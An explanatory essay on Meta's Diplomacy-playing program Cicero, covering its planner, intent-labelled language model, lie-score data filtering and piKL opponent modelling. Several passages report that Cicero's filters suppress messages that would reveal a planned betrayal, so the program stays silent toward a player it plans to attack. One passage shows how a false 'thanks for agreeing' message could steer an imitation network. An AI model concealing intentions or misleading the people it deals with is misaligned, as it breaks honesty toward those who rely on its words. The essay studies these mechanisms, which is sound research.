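# What Cicero's Models of Diplomacy Players Represent and Leave Out

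## Diplomacy, Cicero and what it means to model a player

Cicero is a computer program, built by a team at Meta, that plays the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and then move armies and fleets on a map of Europe. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) presented it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* as the first AI agent to reach human-level performance in the game, including its conversation. The best-known game programs before it had mastered chess, Go and poker, where talking to the opponent gains a player nothing. A Diplomacy player needs allies, so a program that plays well among people has to predict what they will do after they have talked to it and, privately, to each other. To do that, it needs some kind of model of each of the other six players.

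### The game

Allan B. Calhamer devised Diplomacy in 1954, and the first edition went on sale in 1959. The seven powers are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centers. The more centers a player holds, the more units (armies or fleets) they can keep on the board, and a player who holds 18 centers wins outright. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), outright wins are uncommon. Most games end by agreement or at a fixed date, and a scoring rule then divides the points.

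Play starts in 1901, and each year has a spring turn and a fall turn. In each turn, players first talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders simultaneously, one per unit. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighboring region or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water.

The support rule gives players a reason to negotiate. All units are equally strong and there are no dice, so when one army tries to enter a region that another occupies, neither moves. If a second unit supports the attack, the attackers outnumber the defender two to one, and the defender has to retreat or leave the board. The supporting unit may belong to a different player, so two players with a few units each can break a line that neither could break alone. Much of the conversation in a game consists of players asking for this help and offering something in return. They also arrange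 truces, trade gossip about third parties and vouch for their own good faith. Their promises aren't binding, so a player who has promised support can order something else, and the ally finds out only when all the orders are revealed.

Suppose France and England have been fighting over the English Channel, and England offers to withdraw its fleet. France can trust the offer and send its armies inland against Italy, or it can keep them on the coast. In this invented example, France expects 20% of the final points if it turns inland and England leaves, 8% if it turns inland and England attacks, and 14% if it stays on the coast, whatever England does. If p is the probability that England keeps its word, turning inland is worth 20p + 8(1 − p), which is more than 14 only when p is above one half. To choose well, France has to estimate p before it sees England's orders. England has the same problem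 with France's promises.

Bakhtin and colleagues show Cicero in nearly this position. Cicero, playing France, had just asked England whether they should stop fighting. When England agreed to leave the Channel, Cicero put the probability of the withdrawal at 85%, pulled back its own fleet and began to move its armies away from the coast. In another version, England replied "I can't trust that you won't stab me" (in Diplomacy, to stab is to betray an ally). Cicero then predicted an English attack with a probability of about 90%, kept its armies where they were and sent its fleet against Edinburgh. With the invented values above, moving inland is worth 18.2 if the chance of withdrawal is 85% and 9.2 if it is 10%, while staying put is worth 14.

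### Cicero in outline

Cicero consists of a planner, a language model that writes messages to fit the plan, and filters that stop bad messages before they go out.

An *action* is the full set of orders that one player gives to all of its units in one turn. "England moves its Channel fleet to the North Sea" is only part of an action. A *policy* is a probability distribution over the actions a player might take, so Cicero's predicted policy for England is a list of possible English actions with a probability for each. The planner computes a policy for every other player from the board, the recent orders and the messages Cicero has sent and received. Its algorithm weighs how much an action would benefit the player against how likely people are to choose it in that situation.

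To judge benefit, the planner needs a *value function*. In Cicero this is a neural network that estimates each player's expected final score from the board alone, which here means the position and the recent orders, without any of the messages. The researchers trained it by letting the program play against itself, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. Once the planner has predictions for the others, it can work out the expected score of any action a of its own:

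EV(a) = Σ P(b) × V(a, b)

The sum runs over the combinations b of actions the six other players might choose, P(b) is the predicted probability of such a combination, and V(a, b) is the value function's estimate of Cicero's final score on the board that a and b would produce. The French calculation above uses the same formula with only two possible values of b. Cicero picks the action with the highest expected score, except that a small term favors actions that fit the conversation so far.

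The language model has 2.7 billion parameters and learned first from internet text, then from about 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games on webDiplomacy.net. On its own, such a model would write plausible Diplomacy messages with no particular connection to what Cicero was about to do. The planner therefore gives it what the researchers call an *intent*, which here means a list of planned orders for the message's sender and recipient, rather than a state of mind. The model learned from annotated human messages to write messages that fit a given intent. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the message will probably ask for that support.

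The filters then remove messages that make no sense, contradict the intent or would hurt Cicero's position, for instance by warning a victim of an attack. In Cicero's games against people, the classifiers that detect nonsense rejected 53% of all the messages the language model produced. Sometimes the filters reject every candidate message. Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who worked on Cicero, recalls such cases in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes. When Cicero planned to turn on someone, he says, the candidate messages revealed the plan, so the filter for strategic value rejected them all and Cicero sent the player no message.

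Cicero replans every time it sends or receives a message, and when the negotiation period ends, it plays the action from its latest plan.

### The 2022 result

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games anonymously in a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy.net. Each turn allowed five minutes of negotiation, so a game took no more than two hours. The researchers did not tell the other participants that one of the players was a program until after the experiment.

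The games stopped at the end of the in-game year 1908, and each player's score was proportional to the square of the number of centers held. If the seven players finished with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centers, the leader would get 100 out of 238, or 42% of the points, and the player with five centers would get about 10.5%. An even split would give everyone 14.3%. Cicero's mean score was 25.8%, and the mean of its 82 opponents was 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played five or more. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants inside the league.

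The blitz format probably helped Cicero. It occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans or misdescribed the board, and Bakhtin and colleagues think these probably raised few suspicions because everyone was in a hurry and people make similar mistakes. They expect longer negotiation periods, where players discuss plans in more detail, to be harder.

It is also unclear how much Cicero's conversations contributed to its score. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reassessed Cicero's play and confirmed that it can win most games, but concluded that it had not mastered communication and persuasion. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, likewise attributed its success mainly to strategy. If they are right, the 25.8% score is good evidence that Cicero chose strong moves but fairly weak evidence that it understood the people it was talking to.

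General-purpose language models can now play the full game, including negotiation, without special training, using software built by Duffy and colleagues. In their benchmark, each model plays France against six copies of one small model, so the scores don't directly measure how these systems would do against the people Cicero played. *DipLLM* (2025) still used Cicero as the state-of-the-art opponent, but only in the version of the game without conversation. Cicero is also still useful to study because its parts are separate and its designers described each of them in detail. We can find where the program makes a prediction about a person and examine what form that prediction takes. This is much harder with a single large language model that does everything.

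### Moves, attitudes and feelings

Models of a player can differ greatly in what they contain. In the earlier example of England in the Channel, the simplest model of England contains only the probabilities of its moves, with 85% for the fleet withdrawing and 15% for everything else.

A richer model would also include England's *attitudes*, which are states directed at someone or something, such as beliefs, wishes, trust or resentment. England may believe that France is about to attack, want the Channel for itself, and distrust France because of the last three turns. Different attitudes can lead to the same probability of an action. An England that resents France and an England that bears no grudge but sees an easy gain might both attack with a probability of 90%, but an apology would probably work better on the first.

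A *feeling* is a state that there is something it is like to be in, such as felt anger or hurt. Attitudes and feelings often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Someone can resent a former ally for years, including while asleep, and a low mood may not be about anything in particular. Representing a feeling is also different from having one. If a player writes "England is furious" in a notebook, the notebook represents anger but does not feel it. So even if a program recorded its opponents' feelings, whether anything in the program felt them would be a separate question.

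The vocabulary of the Cicero papers makes it easy to lose track of these distinctions, above all the word "belief". In ordinary speech a belief is an attitude: someone takes something to be true. In the Cicero papers it is a probability distribution, nearly always one over actions. The supplementary materials speak of "a policy, or belief distribution over actions", as if the two were interchangeable, and in that usage they are. The same document says that messages affect outcomes "only through beliefs" when Cicero scores a candidate message, which means that the message counts only insofar as it changes the predicted probabilities of the recipient's moves. (In one place the distribution is over types of player, who differ in how closely they stick to human habits when a better move is available. That is still a matter of probabilities.)

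Bakhtin and colleagues write in their abstract that Cicero works by "inferring players' beliefs and intentions", which overstates what the method does if the words are read in their everyday sense. Meta goes further on its web page about Cicero, where it credits the program with reasoning about players' "motivations" and says that Cicero predicts which moves the other players think Cicero will make. In the planner, this apparent belief about a belief is another policy, over Cicero's own actions, computed from the conversation that Cicero shares with the other player.

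This doesn't settle whether attitudes play a part. The network predicts people's moves partly from their conversation, including remarks like England's about trust, so it might keep track of distrust internally even though it outputs only probabilities. Cicero's explicit planning, however, doesn't represent distrust. Bakhtin and colleagues state as a limitation that Cicero reasoned about dialogue purely in terms of the players' actions in the current turn, and did not model how its messages might affect a relationship over the course of a game. Zijlstra, by contrast, explains that a good player lies sparingly because each lie makes the other player less likely to trust them in future.

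Does a program need to represent players' attitudes or feelings to model alliances, trust and likely replies, or are the probabilities of their moves enough? And what does the answer imply for the worry that a program that models people might come to contain something that feels?

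## Intents: how messages are turned into planned moves

Diplomacy players write in ordinary sentences, while Cicero's planner works with orders, and the intent links the two. Bakhtin and colleagues define the intent of a message from player A to player B as the set of actions that A and B are most likely to take, in the current turn and several later ones, "if no further dialogue occurs" after B receives the message. In symbols, the intent z of a message y is

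z = argmax P(a, b | x, y, no further messages)

Here a and b are the actions of A and B over those turns, and x is everything on record before the message: the position, the earlier orders and the earlier conversation. "Argmax" selects the pair of actions with the highest probability. In practice, an intent extends through the next turn in which units move. For a message from fall 1901, it covers the orders for that fall, any units built that winter and the orders for spring 1902.

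Bakhtin and colleagues treat the actions as an approximation of what the message is meant to achieve. The approximation is good for a message like "Please support my army into Belgium" but poor for one like "How are you today?"

### Why final orders make poor labels

A language model that only imitates human messages can negotiate no better than the people it imitates. The researchers wanted the planner to choose good moves and the language model to put them into words. This also means the language model has much less to learn about which moves are legal or sensible.

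To learn to write from a plan, the language model needed many human messages, each labeled with its intent. The webDiplomacy records contain the messages and the orders players finally submitted, but not what the players were planning as they typed. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, human players entered their planned moves before each round of negotiation, which yielded 1,328 plans over 24 games. Because those plans were made before the negotiation, they wouldn't show what each later message proposed.

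Using the final orders as labels would cause two problems. First, players lie. If England promises France support and then attacks, the message offers help but the final orders contain an attack. Second, players change their plans as they talk. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, England asks whether France would like the English fleet in the North Sea to support the French army in Belgium. France replies that this army is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support the move. If we labeled England's opening question with the final orders, the language model would learn to associate an offer to help an army stay where it is with a move to Holland.

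### The network that predicts orders

Since the intents were missing, the team built a network to guess them, called the dialogue-conditional action model. It predicts a player's actions from the board, past orders and messages. The team trained it on games from webDiplomacy, but only about a third of their 125,261 games included conversation.

The network's input and output are both text. The input includes the conversation, the position, the earlier orders, the players' votes for a draw, the game settings and a rating of the player's skill from 1 to 5. In the output, "A VEN TRI; F NAP ION" means that the army in Venice moves to Trieste and the fleet in Naples moves to the Ionian Sea. During training, the network received the conversation from a real game and learned to produce the orders that the player then submitted.

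The team started with BART-large, an existing general-purpose language network, and trained it first to predict the next message in Diplomacy conversations and then to predict orders. Training it on messages first mattered for the accuracy of the labels.

Cicero plays with a second version of this labeling network, which the researchers trained in much the same way. This version predicts the actions of all seven players from one player's point of view and supplies the anchor policy, the human-like policy from which planning starts.

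### The lie score

A message's label should match what the message proposes. Diplomacy players sometimes promise support and then attack, and an action model trained on every turn would learn this pattern. That would help it predict what players do, but it would make the labels less accurate. The researchers therefore looked for turns in which the orders didn't match the conversation and removed them from the action model's training data.

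They had no list of lies to go by, so they gave each turn a "lie score":

L(sₜ, Dₜ) = maxᵢ,ⱼ Σₘ Pᵢ→ⱼ(m | sₜ₊₁, Dₜ)

In this formula, sₜ is the state of the game in turn t, Dₜ is that turn's conversation, and sₜ₊₁ is the state at the start of the next turn, after everyone has seen the orders. The sum runs over a set M of accusing messages m, such as "you lied to me last turn". Pᵢ→ⱼ(m | sₜ₊₁, Dₜ) is the probability that player i would open the next turn by writing m to player j. These probabilities come from a language model trained on Diplomacy messages without intents, which weren't yet available. The formula then takes the highest total for any pair of players.

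Suppose M contained just two accusations, and England had promised to support France into Burgundy. If England gave the support, the language model might assign the two accusations from France probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0002, for a total of 0.0003. If England attacked France instead, the probabilities might be 0.004 and 0.006, for a total of 0.01. (These numbers are invented.) Both totals are small because any exact sentence is improbable, but the researchers only needed to rank the turns. They dropped the 5% with the highest totals and called the rest the "truthful" subset.

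So the score measures lying indirectly, by how likely a player would be to write something like "you lied to me last turn", given what everyone had said and then done. *It Takes Two to Lie*, a 2020 study of deception in Diplomacy, measured lying directly by having senders mark whether they meant each of 17,289 messages truthfully and receivers mark whether they believed it. The lie score uses no such labels, and it doesn't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. A player who mistypes an order will probably get the same accusation as one who planned a betrayal. A betrayal that victims usually accept in silence would get a low score. When the score is used to clean the training data, treating a mistake as a lie is harmless, since the words and the orders don't match in either case, but missing silent betrayals leaves some misleading turns in.

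The filtering of Cicero's training data drew on something close to resentment. People who write "you lied to me last turn" are often angry, and the language model can predict such messages only because players tend to write them after someone has let them down. The researchers used that pattern to calculate a single number for a turn, which determined whether the turn stayed in the training data. The number doesn't identify who is angry with whom, it doesn't carry over to later turns, and Cicero doesn't compute it while playing. The language model may or may not internally represent the victim's grievance, but the procedure works the same way in either case, as long as the predicted probabilities are roughly right.

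### Cutting the conversation and inventing an agreement

The researchers then used the action model, trained on the truthful subset, to label messages. For each message, they gave the model only the conversation up to and including that message, so that later changes of plan wouldn't affect the label. When the model labels England's question about Belgium, its input doesn't include France's reply about Holland, so it predicts that the French army will stay in Belgium with English support.

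Bakhtin and colleagues gave the model every message the sender had sent or received when it predicted the sender's actions, but only the messages between the sender and the recipient when it predicted the recipient's actions. If England sends Germany a proposal after Germany has spent an hour plotting with Russia, the Russian conversation might pull Germany's predicted orders away from England's proposal. Without that conversation, the model predicts as though Germany were coordinating with England alone.

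They then added two invented messages, in which the sender and the recipient each tell the other "I've entered those orders". Without these messages, many proposals would get the wrong label. If England asks Germany for a large favor, Germany will most likely say no or ignore the request, so a prediction based on the request alone might leave the German army where it is. With the added messages, the model predicts the orders that would follow if both players accepted the proposal.

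This departs a little from the definition of an intent. If Germany would refuse a request, the intent by definition is a set of actions in which Germany refuses, but in the label Germany complies. The departure helps the labels closely reflect the content of the messages, as the researchers wanted. As a result, the label describes what the message asks for, which may differ from what is likely to happen.

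Finally, the researchers stored the predicted actions of both players with the message as its intent. They did this for every message in the language model's training data, including the lies. The 5% cut removed turns only from the action model's training data, so lies from those turns still got labels. Suppose a player wrote "I'll support you into Burgundy" and then attacked. The action model's input for labeling this message included the promise and the invented agreement but not the attack, so the label should contain the support. The language model thus learns to write this promise when the plan contains the support, even though some of its training examples come from players who broke the promise.

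### How well the labels match the messages

To test the procedure, the researchers listed by hand the orders mentioned in 194 messages, then counted how often the predicted actions contained those orders. A basic action model's predictions did so for 77% of the messages. Starting from a network that had already learned to predict Diplomacy messages raised the figure to 87%, adding the invented agreement raised it to 93%, and training on the truthful subset raised it to 97%. The last improvement amounts to about eight messages.

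An action includes an order for every unit, but the test checks only the orders mentioned in the message. If a player asks Germany to move one army, the label passes as long as it includes that move, whatever orders it gives the other German units. The 97% result therefore shows that the labels include the moves proposed in messages, but not that the remaining orders are right.

Many messages don't propose any orders. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports that annotators found no in-game move in 4,412 of 8,878 utterances from human games, about half. One example is "Lemme think about your idea". Another 3,306 utterances left out some detail, such as which unit was to move, and 562 were agreements that didn't spell out what the player was agreeing to. Only 598 contained full information. Cicero's procedure gives all these messages the same form of intent, a complete set of orders for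 both players. For "Lemme think about your idea", these orders can only reflect the position and the earlier conversation, because the message adds almost no information.

### Writing messages to fit an intent

The researchers then trained Cicero's language model on the labeled messages. For each message, the model received the context x and the intent z and had to predict the text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word). Training minimized

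−Σ log P(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁, z)

where yₖ is the k-th token of the human message and the sum runs over all its tokens. The quantity is small when the model gives high probabilities to the words that the person really wrote. An intent that includes an army moving to Burgundy makes the word "Burgundy" more likely in the message, so the model can reduce the quantity by paying attention to the intent. If the labels had nothing to do with the messages, it would learn to ignore them, and they would be useless for controlling it. This is why the team put so much work into matching labels to content.

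During a game, the planner supplies the intent. Bakhtin and colleagues showed its effect by giving the model three different intents for England in the same position. When England planned to land an army in Belgium with French and German help, the message to France asked for support there. The intent specifies the moves but not which of them a message mentions. When England planned to land in Norway and also enter the Barents Sea, a hostile move against Russia, the message to Germany mentioned both moves, but the message to Russia asked only whether Russia minded an English army in Norway. Russia got the same message word for word under the third intent, which left out the Barents Sea.

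To measure quality, the team compared this model with two simpler ones. One was given the conversation and the game state but no intent, and the other was given only the conversation. Each generated messages for 126 situations, and two expert Diplomacy players rated them.

| What the model saw | Fits the game state | Fits the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% | 8.02 |
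| Conversation and game state | 84% | 83% | 29% | 7.94 |
| Conversation, game state and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% | 7.70 |

"High quality" here means notably better than what an average human player would write. Perplexity, measured separately on held-out human messages, expresses how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to a choice among eight equally likely tokens. The drop from 7.94 to 7.70 compounds across tokens, making the human's actual wording of a 20-token message about 1.8 times as probable on average.

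The two judges were authors of the paper, and they chose situations they found interesting. They knew that models had written all the messages, but not which model had written each one. The gain from 83% to 93% is 12 messages out of 126. In the top row, the messages from a model that saw neither the board nor a plan still fitted the plan 76% of the time. A message that doesn't mention any orders can probably fit a plan fairly easily.

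Simulated games did not show that intents helped Cicero. A version without intents or filters averaged 35.5% of the points against six copies of a program that imitates human players, while the full Cicero averaged 32.0%. Against six copies of Cicero, the version without intents or filters scored 14.5%, close to an even share. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that games against the imitating program are a poor test of conversation. They say the program had learned that people who send many friendly messages tend to be friendly, so it cooperated with whoever wrote the most. A Cicero without filters writes more. The explanation is plausible, but it leaves the expert ratings and the perplexity figures as the main evidence that intents improved Cicero's messages.

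### What drops out of a message

One of the 194 hand-labeled test messages reads "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" The researchers labeled it with a single order, moving the army in Munich to Burgundy. If England sent this message to Germany, the procedure would cut the conversation after the question, add the two invented agreements and predict both players' actions. The resulting label would contain the move to Burgundy, orders for all the other German and English units, and a guess at what both players will do up to the next movement turn.

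England could have made the same request in other ways. The variants below are invented, and the middle column shows what the procedure should produce for each if it works as intended.

| England's message | Orders in the label that the message concerns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" | Munich to Burgundy | That Germany hasn't agreed yet |
| "You've been a wonderful ally. Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" | Munich to Burgundy | The warmth |
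| "Can you move Munich to Burgundy? France is about to turn on us both." | Munich to Burgundy | The reason |
| "If you move Munich to Burgundy, I'll stay out of Denmark." | Munich to Burgundy; no English unit enters Denmark | The condition |
| "Move Munich to Burgundy or I'll take Denmark." | Munich to Burgundy; no English unit enters Denmark | The threat |

The last two rows have the same label, although one message offers a deal and the other threatens an attack. The procedure assumes that both players have agreed, so it gives the orders for the case in which Germany complies, and England then stays out of Denmark under both messages. The label leaves out what England would do if Germany refused. But most people would react very differently to the two messages, and would remember the threat.

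A sample training input that Bakhtin and colleagues published shows the same loss. Turkey asks Austria for support into the Ionian Sea, explaining that it can't have Italy in the Aegean. The label has Austria's fleet in Greece supporting the Turkish fleet into the Ionian, but it leaves out Turkey's worry about Italy. It also includes seven other orders for that turn that the message doesn't mention, a new Austrian army in the winter, and the orders for the following spring.

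Intents also represent longer commitments poorly. In one of the games played for *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Cicero, as Turkey, proposed an alliance to a human playing Italy, who accepted on the condition that Turkey didn't build too many fleets. An intent can represent such an alliance only through the orders the two players would issue up to the next movement turn. Two players who have agreed to fight together for the whole game could therefore have the same intents as two who happen to want the same thing this year.

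Warmth and threats are still present in the network's input. The action model takes the full text of a message as input when it predicts orders, so if people in the training games obeyed threats less often than polite requests, it may have learned that pattern. The language model takes the earlier conversation as input and has learned how people phrase things, so Cicero's messages can be friendly without anything friendly in the intent. For the first message of a game, when there is no earlier conversation to set the style, the team added two friendly messages written by Diplomacy experts to the model's input. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of messages, the judges preferred the version with this addition 73% of the time. Cicero's tone therefore comes from imitating people, while the planner works only on the moves.

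### The richer intents that the team rejected

Bakhtin and colleagues considered three ways to put more into an intent: telling the language model to concentrate on certain actions, adding the actions of third parties, and asking for a particular tone. They decided against all of them, for three reasons.

The most practical reason is that richer intents are harder to add to human messages. The action model can learn from the final orders in a game record, but webDiplomacy has no record of tone, and a message about a third party may concern moves that neither correspondent controls. People can annotate such things by hand, but this takes work. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* annotates the meaning of a message as a structure of concepts, which can include alliances, threats and demilitarized zones as well as moves. After training on several thousand hand-annotated examples, its automatic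 parser scored 66.6 out of 100 for agreement with the human annotations, up from 22.8 before it had seen any Diplomacy text. This score measures the overlap of whole structures, so we can't compare it directly with Cicero's 97%, but it suggests that reliable labels of this kind would have been hard to get for 12.9 million messages.

The researchers also say that richer intents are harder for the planner to choose. Cicero's planner compares actions by the boards they lead to, so it can rate a move to Belgium above a move to Norway. A warm message and a cold one lead to the same board unless they change what the recipient does. To choose a tone, the planner would have to predict how each tone would change the recipient's actions, as well as search through the moves.

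They also worried that unusual intents would take the language model outside the range of its training data, where its output becomes unreliable. Even Cicero's simple intents sometimes caused this problem. When Cicero planned to attack the player it was writing to, the intent included that attack, and the model had few examples to learn from because people seldom announce their attacks honestly. A setting for tone would have added more combinations that are rare in the training data, such as a cheerful message paired with a plan to attack its reader.

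These are engineering reasons. They don't show that tone or trust has no effect on how people play, and the team didn't claim this. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that using planned actions as intents limited Cicero's control over some useful parts of negotiation, such as revealing information strategically, asking questions and explaining its own moves. Cicero does ask questions and give explanations, but it does so because people wrote similar messages in similar positions, and the planner can't request them.

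## Predicting what each player will do

To choose an intent, and later its orders, Cicero needs a probability for each action the other six players might take. The dialogue-conditional action model produces these probabilities. Cicero uses them only as the anchor policy, which a planning algorithm then corrects, although the simplest design would use them directly as the prediction.

### Why imitation alone fails

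In the simple design, called behavioral cloning, a network learns to copy what people did in each situation. The *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* give an example of how this goes wrong. England's opening moves pointed toward Norway, and the network gave a probability of about 94% that England would convoy an army there. The researchers then added one message from Russia to the network's input: "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, but Russia would much prefer the English army in Belgium. The network now gave a probability of 85% that England would convoy the army to Belgium.

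The researchers' hypothesis is that the network learned a correlation and misses its cause. In human games, people thank each other for an agreement almost only when they have made one, so the message reliably goes together with the orders. But the message doesn't produce the orders. Both come from the agreement, and here there wasn't one. Anyone could steer a program that simply followed this network by thanking it for favors it had never promised. (The team had turned the same tendency to its advantage when it added invented agreements to the conversations it was labeling.)

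A network that copies people's moves also tends to play worse than they do, because strong players plan ahead and the network does so only to a limited extent. In simulated games against six copies of Cicero, a program that imitated human orders and messages averaged 4.5% of the points.

The opposite approach is to drop the human data and let a program learn by playing against itself. This works very well in chess, but Diplomacy has many possible conventions for cooperating, and a program that learns alone may settle on ones that people don't use. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a program, DORA, played no-press Diplomacy, the version without conversation, in a tournament with 62 human participants. DORA's average score was 13%, slightly less than an even share, and it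 ranked 32nd of the 43 players with at least five games. An expert who reviewed its games without knowing which program had played them wrote that it "doesn't seem to understand or account for vindictiveness over always playing best". As Turkey, DORA repeatedly seemed to play as if Russia wouldn't attack.

### piKL: habit weighed against advantage

piKL combines the two approaches. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced it for games in which players move simultaneously. The algorithm assumes that each player wants a high expected score and also wants to stay close to the anchor policy. In symbols, a player with policy π and anchor policy τ maximizes

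U(π) = EV(π) − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

EV(π) is the player's expected score, given what the others are likely to do. KL(π ‖ τ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from τ:

KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / τ(a))

The sum runs over the player's possible actions a. The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as π shifts probability to actions that are rare under τ. The anchor strength λ (lambda) sets the price of that distance. For fixed expected scores, the policy that maximizes U gives each action a probability proportional to

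τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the expected score of action a.

In this invented example, England has told France that it will leave the Channel, and can now either withdraw or attack. The anchor policy gives withdrawing a probability of 0.9 and attacking 0.1. England's expected score is 0.150 if it withdraws and 0.160 if it attacks (15% and 16% of the final points), so attacking is worth 0.01 more.

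With λ = 0.03, the extra 0.01 multiplies the odds of an attack by exp(0.01 / 0.03), about 1.40. The anchor odds of 1 to 9 become 1.40 to 9, a probability of about 13%. With λ = 0.003 and the same anchor policy and scores, the multiplier is exp(0.01 / 0.003), about 28, so the odds become 28 to 9 and the probability about 76%. A large λ keeps the prediction close to what people usually do in such a position after such a conversation, while a small λ lets a slight advantage outweigh habit. The team's rule of thumb is that λ is the gain in expected score that multiplies the odds of the better action by e, about 2.7.

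In a real turn the expected scores aren't fixed, because the value of England's attack depends on what France does, and the value of France's defense depends on England. piKL therefore works in rounds. In round t, it computes Q(a) for every action against the average policies that the other players have reached so far, and applies the formula above to get a new policy for each player. It then mixes this policy into the running average:

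average after round t = (t − 1)/t × previous average + 1/t × new policy

Jacob and colleagues prove that these averages converge to an equilibrium, in which each player's policy is the best one given the others' policies and the penalty for departing from the anchor policy. Their method generalizes an older model from economics, the quantal response equilibrium, in which imperfect players choose an action less often the worse its expected result. The anchor policy in piKL adds information, missing from the older model, about which mistakes people tend to make.

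Jacob and colleagues tested piKL's predictions of human play on 226 games of no-press Diplomacy. Compared with imitation, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted unit orders about as accurately and scored 1.4 times as much against imitating opponents. With λ = 0.001, it was stronger and more accurate than the same kind of search without an anchor. Planning around an imitation policy had clearly improved predictions of human moves in chess and Go, but the researchers found no clear improvement in Diplomacy.

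Later descriptions claim more than this. The supplementary materials to the Cicero paper cite the same work for the claim that piKL models strong human players better than imitation alone, and list Diplomacy among the games this covers. Meta AI also writes that piKL "better models human play" than supervised learning. For no-press Diplomacy, the original experiment supports the claim that piKL plays better than imitation alone and predicts moves equally well. For the full game, the Cicero papers don't report how often the predictions for human opponents were correct. The clearest reason to prefer piKL's predictions there is that they are harder to manipulate with a message like Russia's.

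### Player types

Using a single λ for all players assumes that advantage sways them equally. In their no-press paper, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced it with a probability distribution over several values of λ and called the resulting algorithm DiL-piKL ("distributional lambda piKL"). In each round, the algorithm draws a λ for each player and uses it to compute that player's policy. Over many rounds, the prediction becomes a mixture of the policies computed with different values of λ.

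They suggest interpreting each value of λ as a type of player. A player with a high λ mostly does what people usually do in such a situation, while a player with a low λ mostly takes whichever action is expected to earn the most points. The distribution over λ then represents what everyone at the table would assume about a player before knowing the player's type.

For Cicero, the team used six values of λ, equally likely and evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.3. The table applies them to the English promise. The middle column uses the earlier scores, where the attack is worth 0.01 more than withdrawing. In the right-hand column, the attack is much more tempting. The calculation holds the scores fixed and leaves out an adjustment of λ described below.

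| λ | Chance of attack, if worth 0.01 more | Chance of attack, if worth 0.05 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.0031 | 73% | over 99% |
| 0.0098 | 24% | 95% |
| 0.031 | 13% | 36% |
| 0.096 | 11% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 12% |
| Average of the six | 39% | 60% |

Based on England's message, the anchor policy put the chance of an attack at 10%. The mixture raises it to 39% when England would gain a little by breaking its promise and to 60% when it would gain a lot. Cicero deals with lies by using the message to set the anchor policy and then considering whether the player would gain by doing something else. Bakhtin and colleagues say that it makes no explicit prediction of whether a message is deceptive. Types with a high λ still follow the anchor almost completely, so a false promise has some effect even when the player would gain a lot by breaking it.

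The planner also adjusts the six values to the position. It runs 100 simulations of play up to the next negotiation or movement turn and measures how much the player's estimated score varies. If the standard deviation is 0.05, which is typical at the start of a game, the values hardly change. If it is 0.10, they double, and if the score hardly varies, they fall to about a fifth of their original size. The researchers had noticed informally that people seem less sensitive to a given difference in score when more is uncertain. On the first turn of the game, they also multiplied all the values by ten so that Cicero would play and expect the variety of openings that people play.

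A player's type is probably the closest thing to a character trait in Cicero's planner. Apart from the skill rating in the action model's input, nothing else in the planner describes a player's general disposition. Like a trait, a type influences many different choices, and other players can't observe it directly. During planning, the algorithm also draws a type for Cicero, because the other players don't know how closely Cicero will stick to the usual moves.

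But Cicero doesn't infer which type a particular person is. It starts every turn with the same six values for every player, equally likely, and only the position changes their scale. Suppose England keeps its word in the situation from the middle column. The type with λ = 0.001 would almost never have done that, while the type with λ = 0.3 would have done it 90% of the time. If types were treated as lasting traits, England's choice would be evidence that it is closer to an imitator, and Bayes' rule would lower the chance of an attack in an identical situation from 39% to 19%. Cicero doesn't make this calculation, so England's loyalty can affect Cicero's next prediction only through the new position on the board and the anchor policy, whose input includes the recent orders and the conversation.

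Bakhtin and colleagues also give a second interpretation of their method, which doesn't involve types. With a single λ, an action's probability falls exponentially with the value it gives up, so much worse actions become practically impossible. A mixture of λ values has a "fatter-tailed distribution" and leaves those actions some probability. To use invented numbers, if two actions are equally common among people but one is worth 0.10 less, the worse action gets a probability of about 0.004% with λ = 0.0098 alone and about 12% with all six values. The mixture's prediction is safer for planning, whether or not people come in types.

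Human players use what they know of each other's styles to decide whom to trust, which Bakhtin and colleagues call a significant part of Diplomacy. Nobody in Cicero's league could see usernames during games, so Cicero couldn't have recognized an opponent from an earlier game. It could have learned something about each player's style within a game, but its planner has no variable for style. The scale between imitator and value-maximizer also has no place for a vindictive player who gives up points to punish a traitor. Cicero can predict such revenge only if the action model learned from human games that people take revenge in similar circumstances.

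### One turn, step by step

A unit has 26 legal orders on average, so a player with five units has nearly twelve million possible actions. The planner reduces these to a shortlist of 35 for each player. It samples 30 actions from the action model. It also draws up to 1,024 samples from a second network, which takes less compute and ignores the conversation, and keeps the 30 to which that network assigns the highest probabilities. The action model then rates all 60, and the planner keeps the 35 it rates most probable. The second network was trained through self-play, so its samples can include strong moves that people rarely think of. An action that isn't on the shortlist gets a probability of zero, even if it would be excellent for the player.

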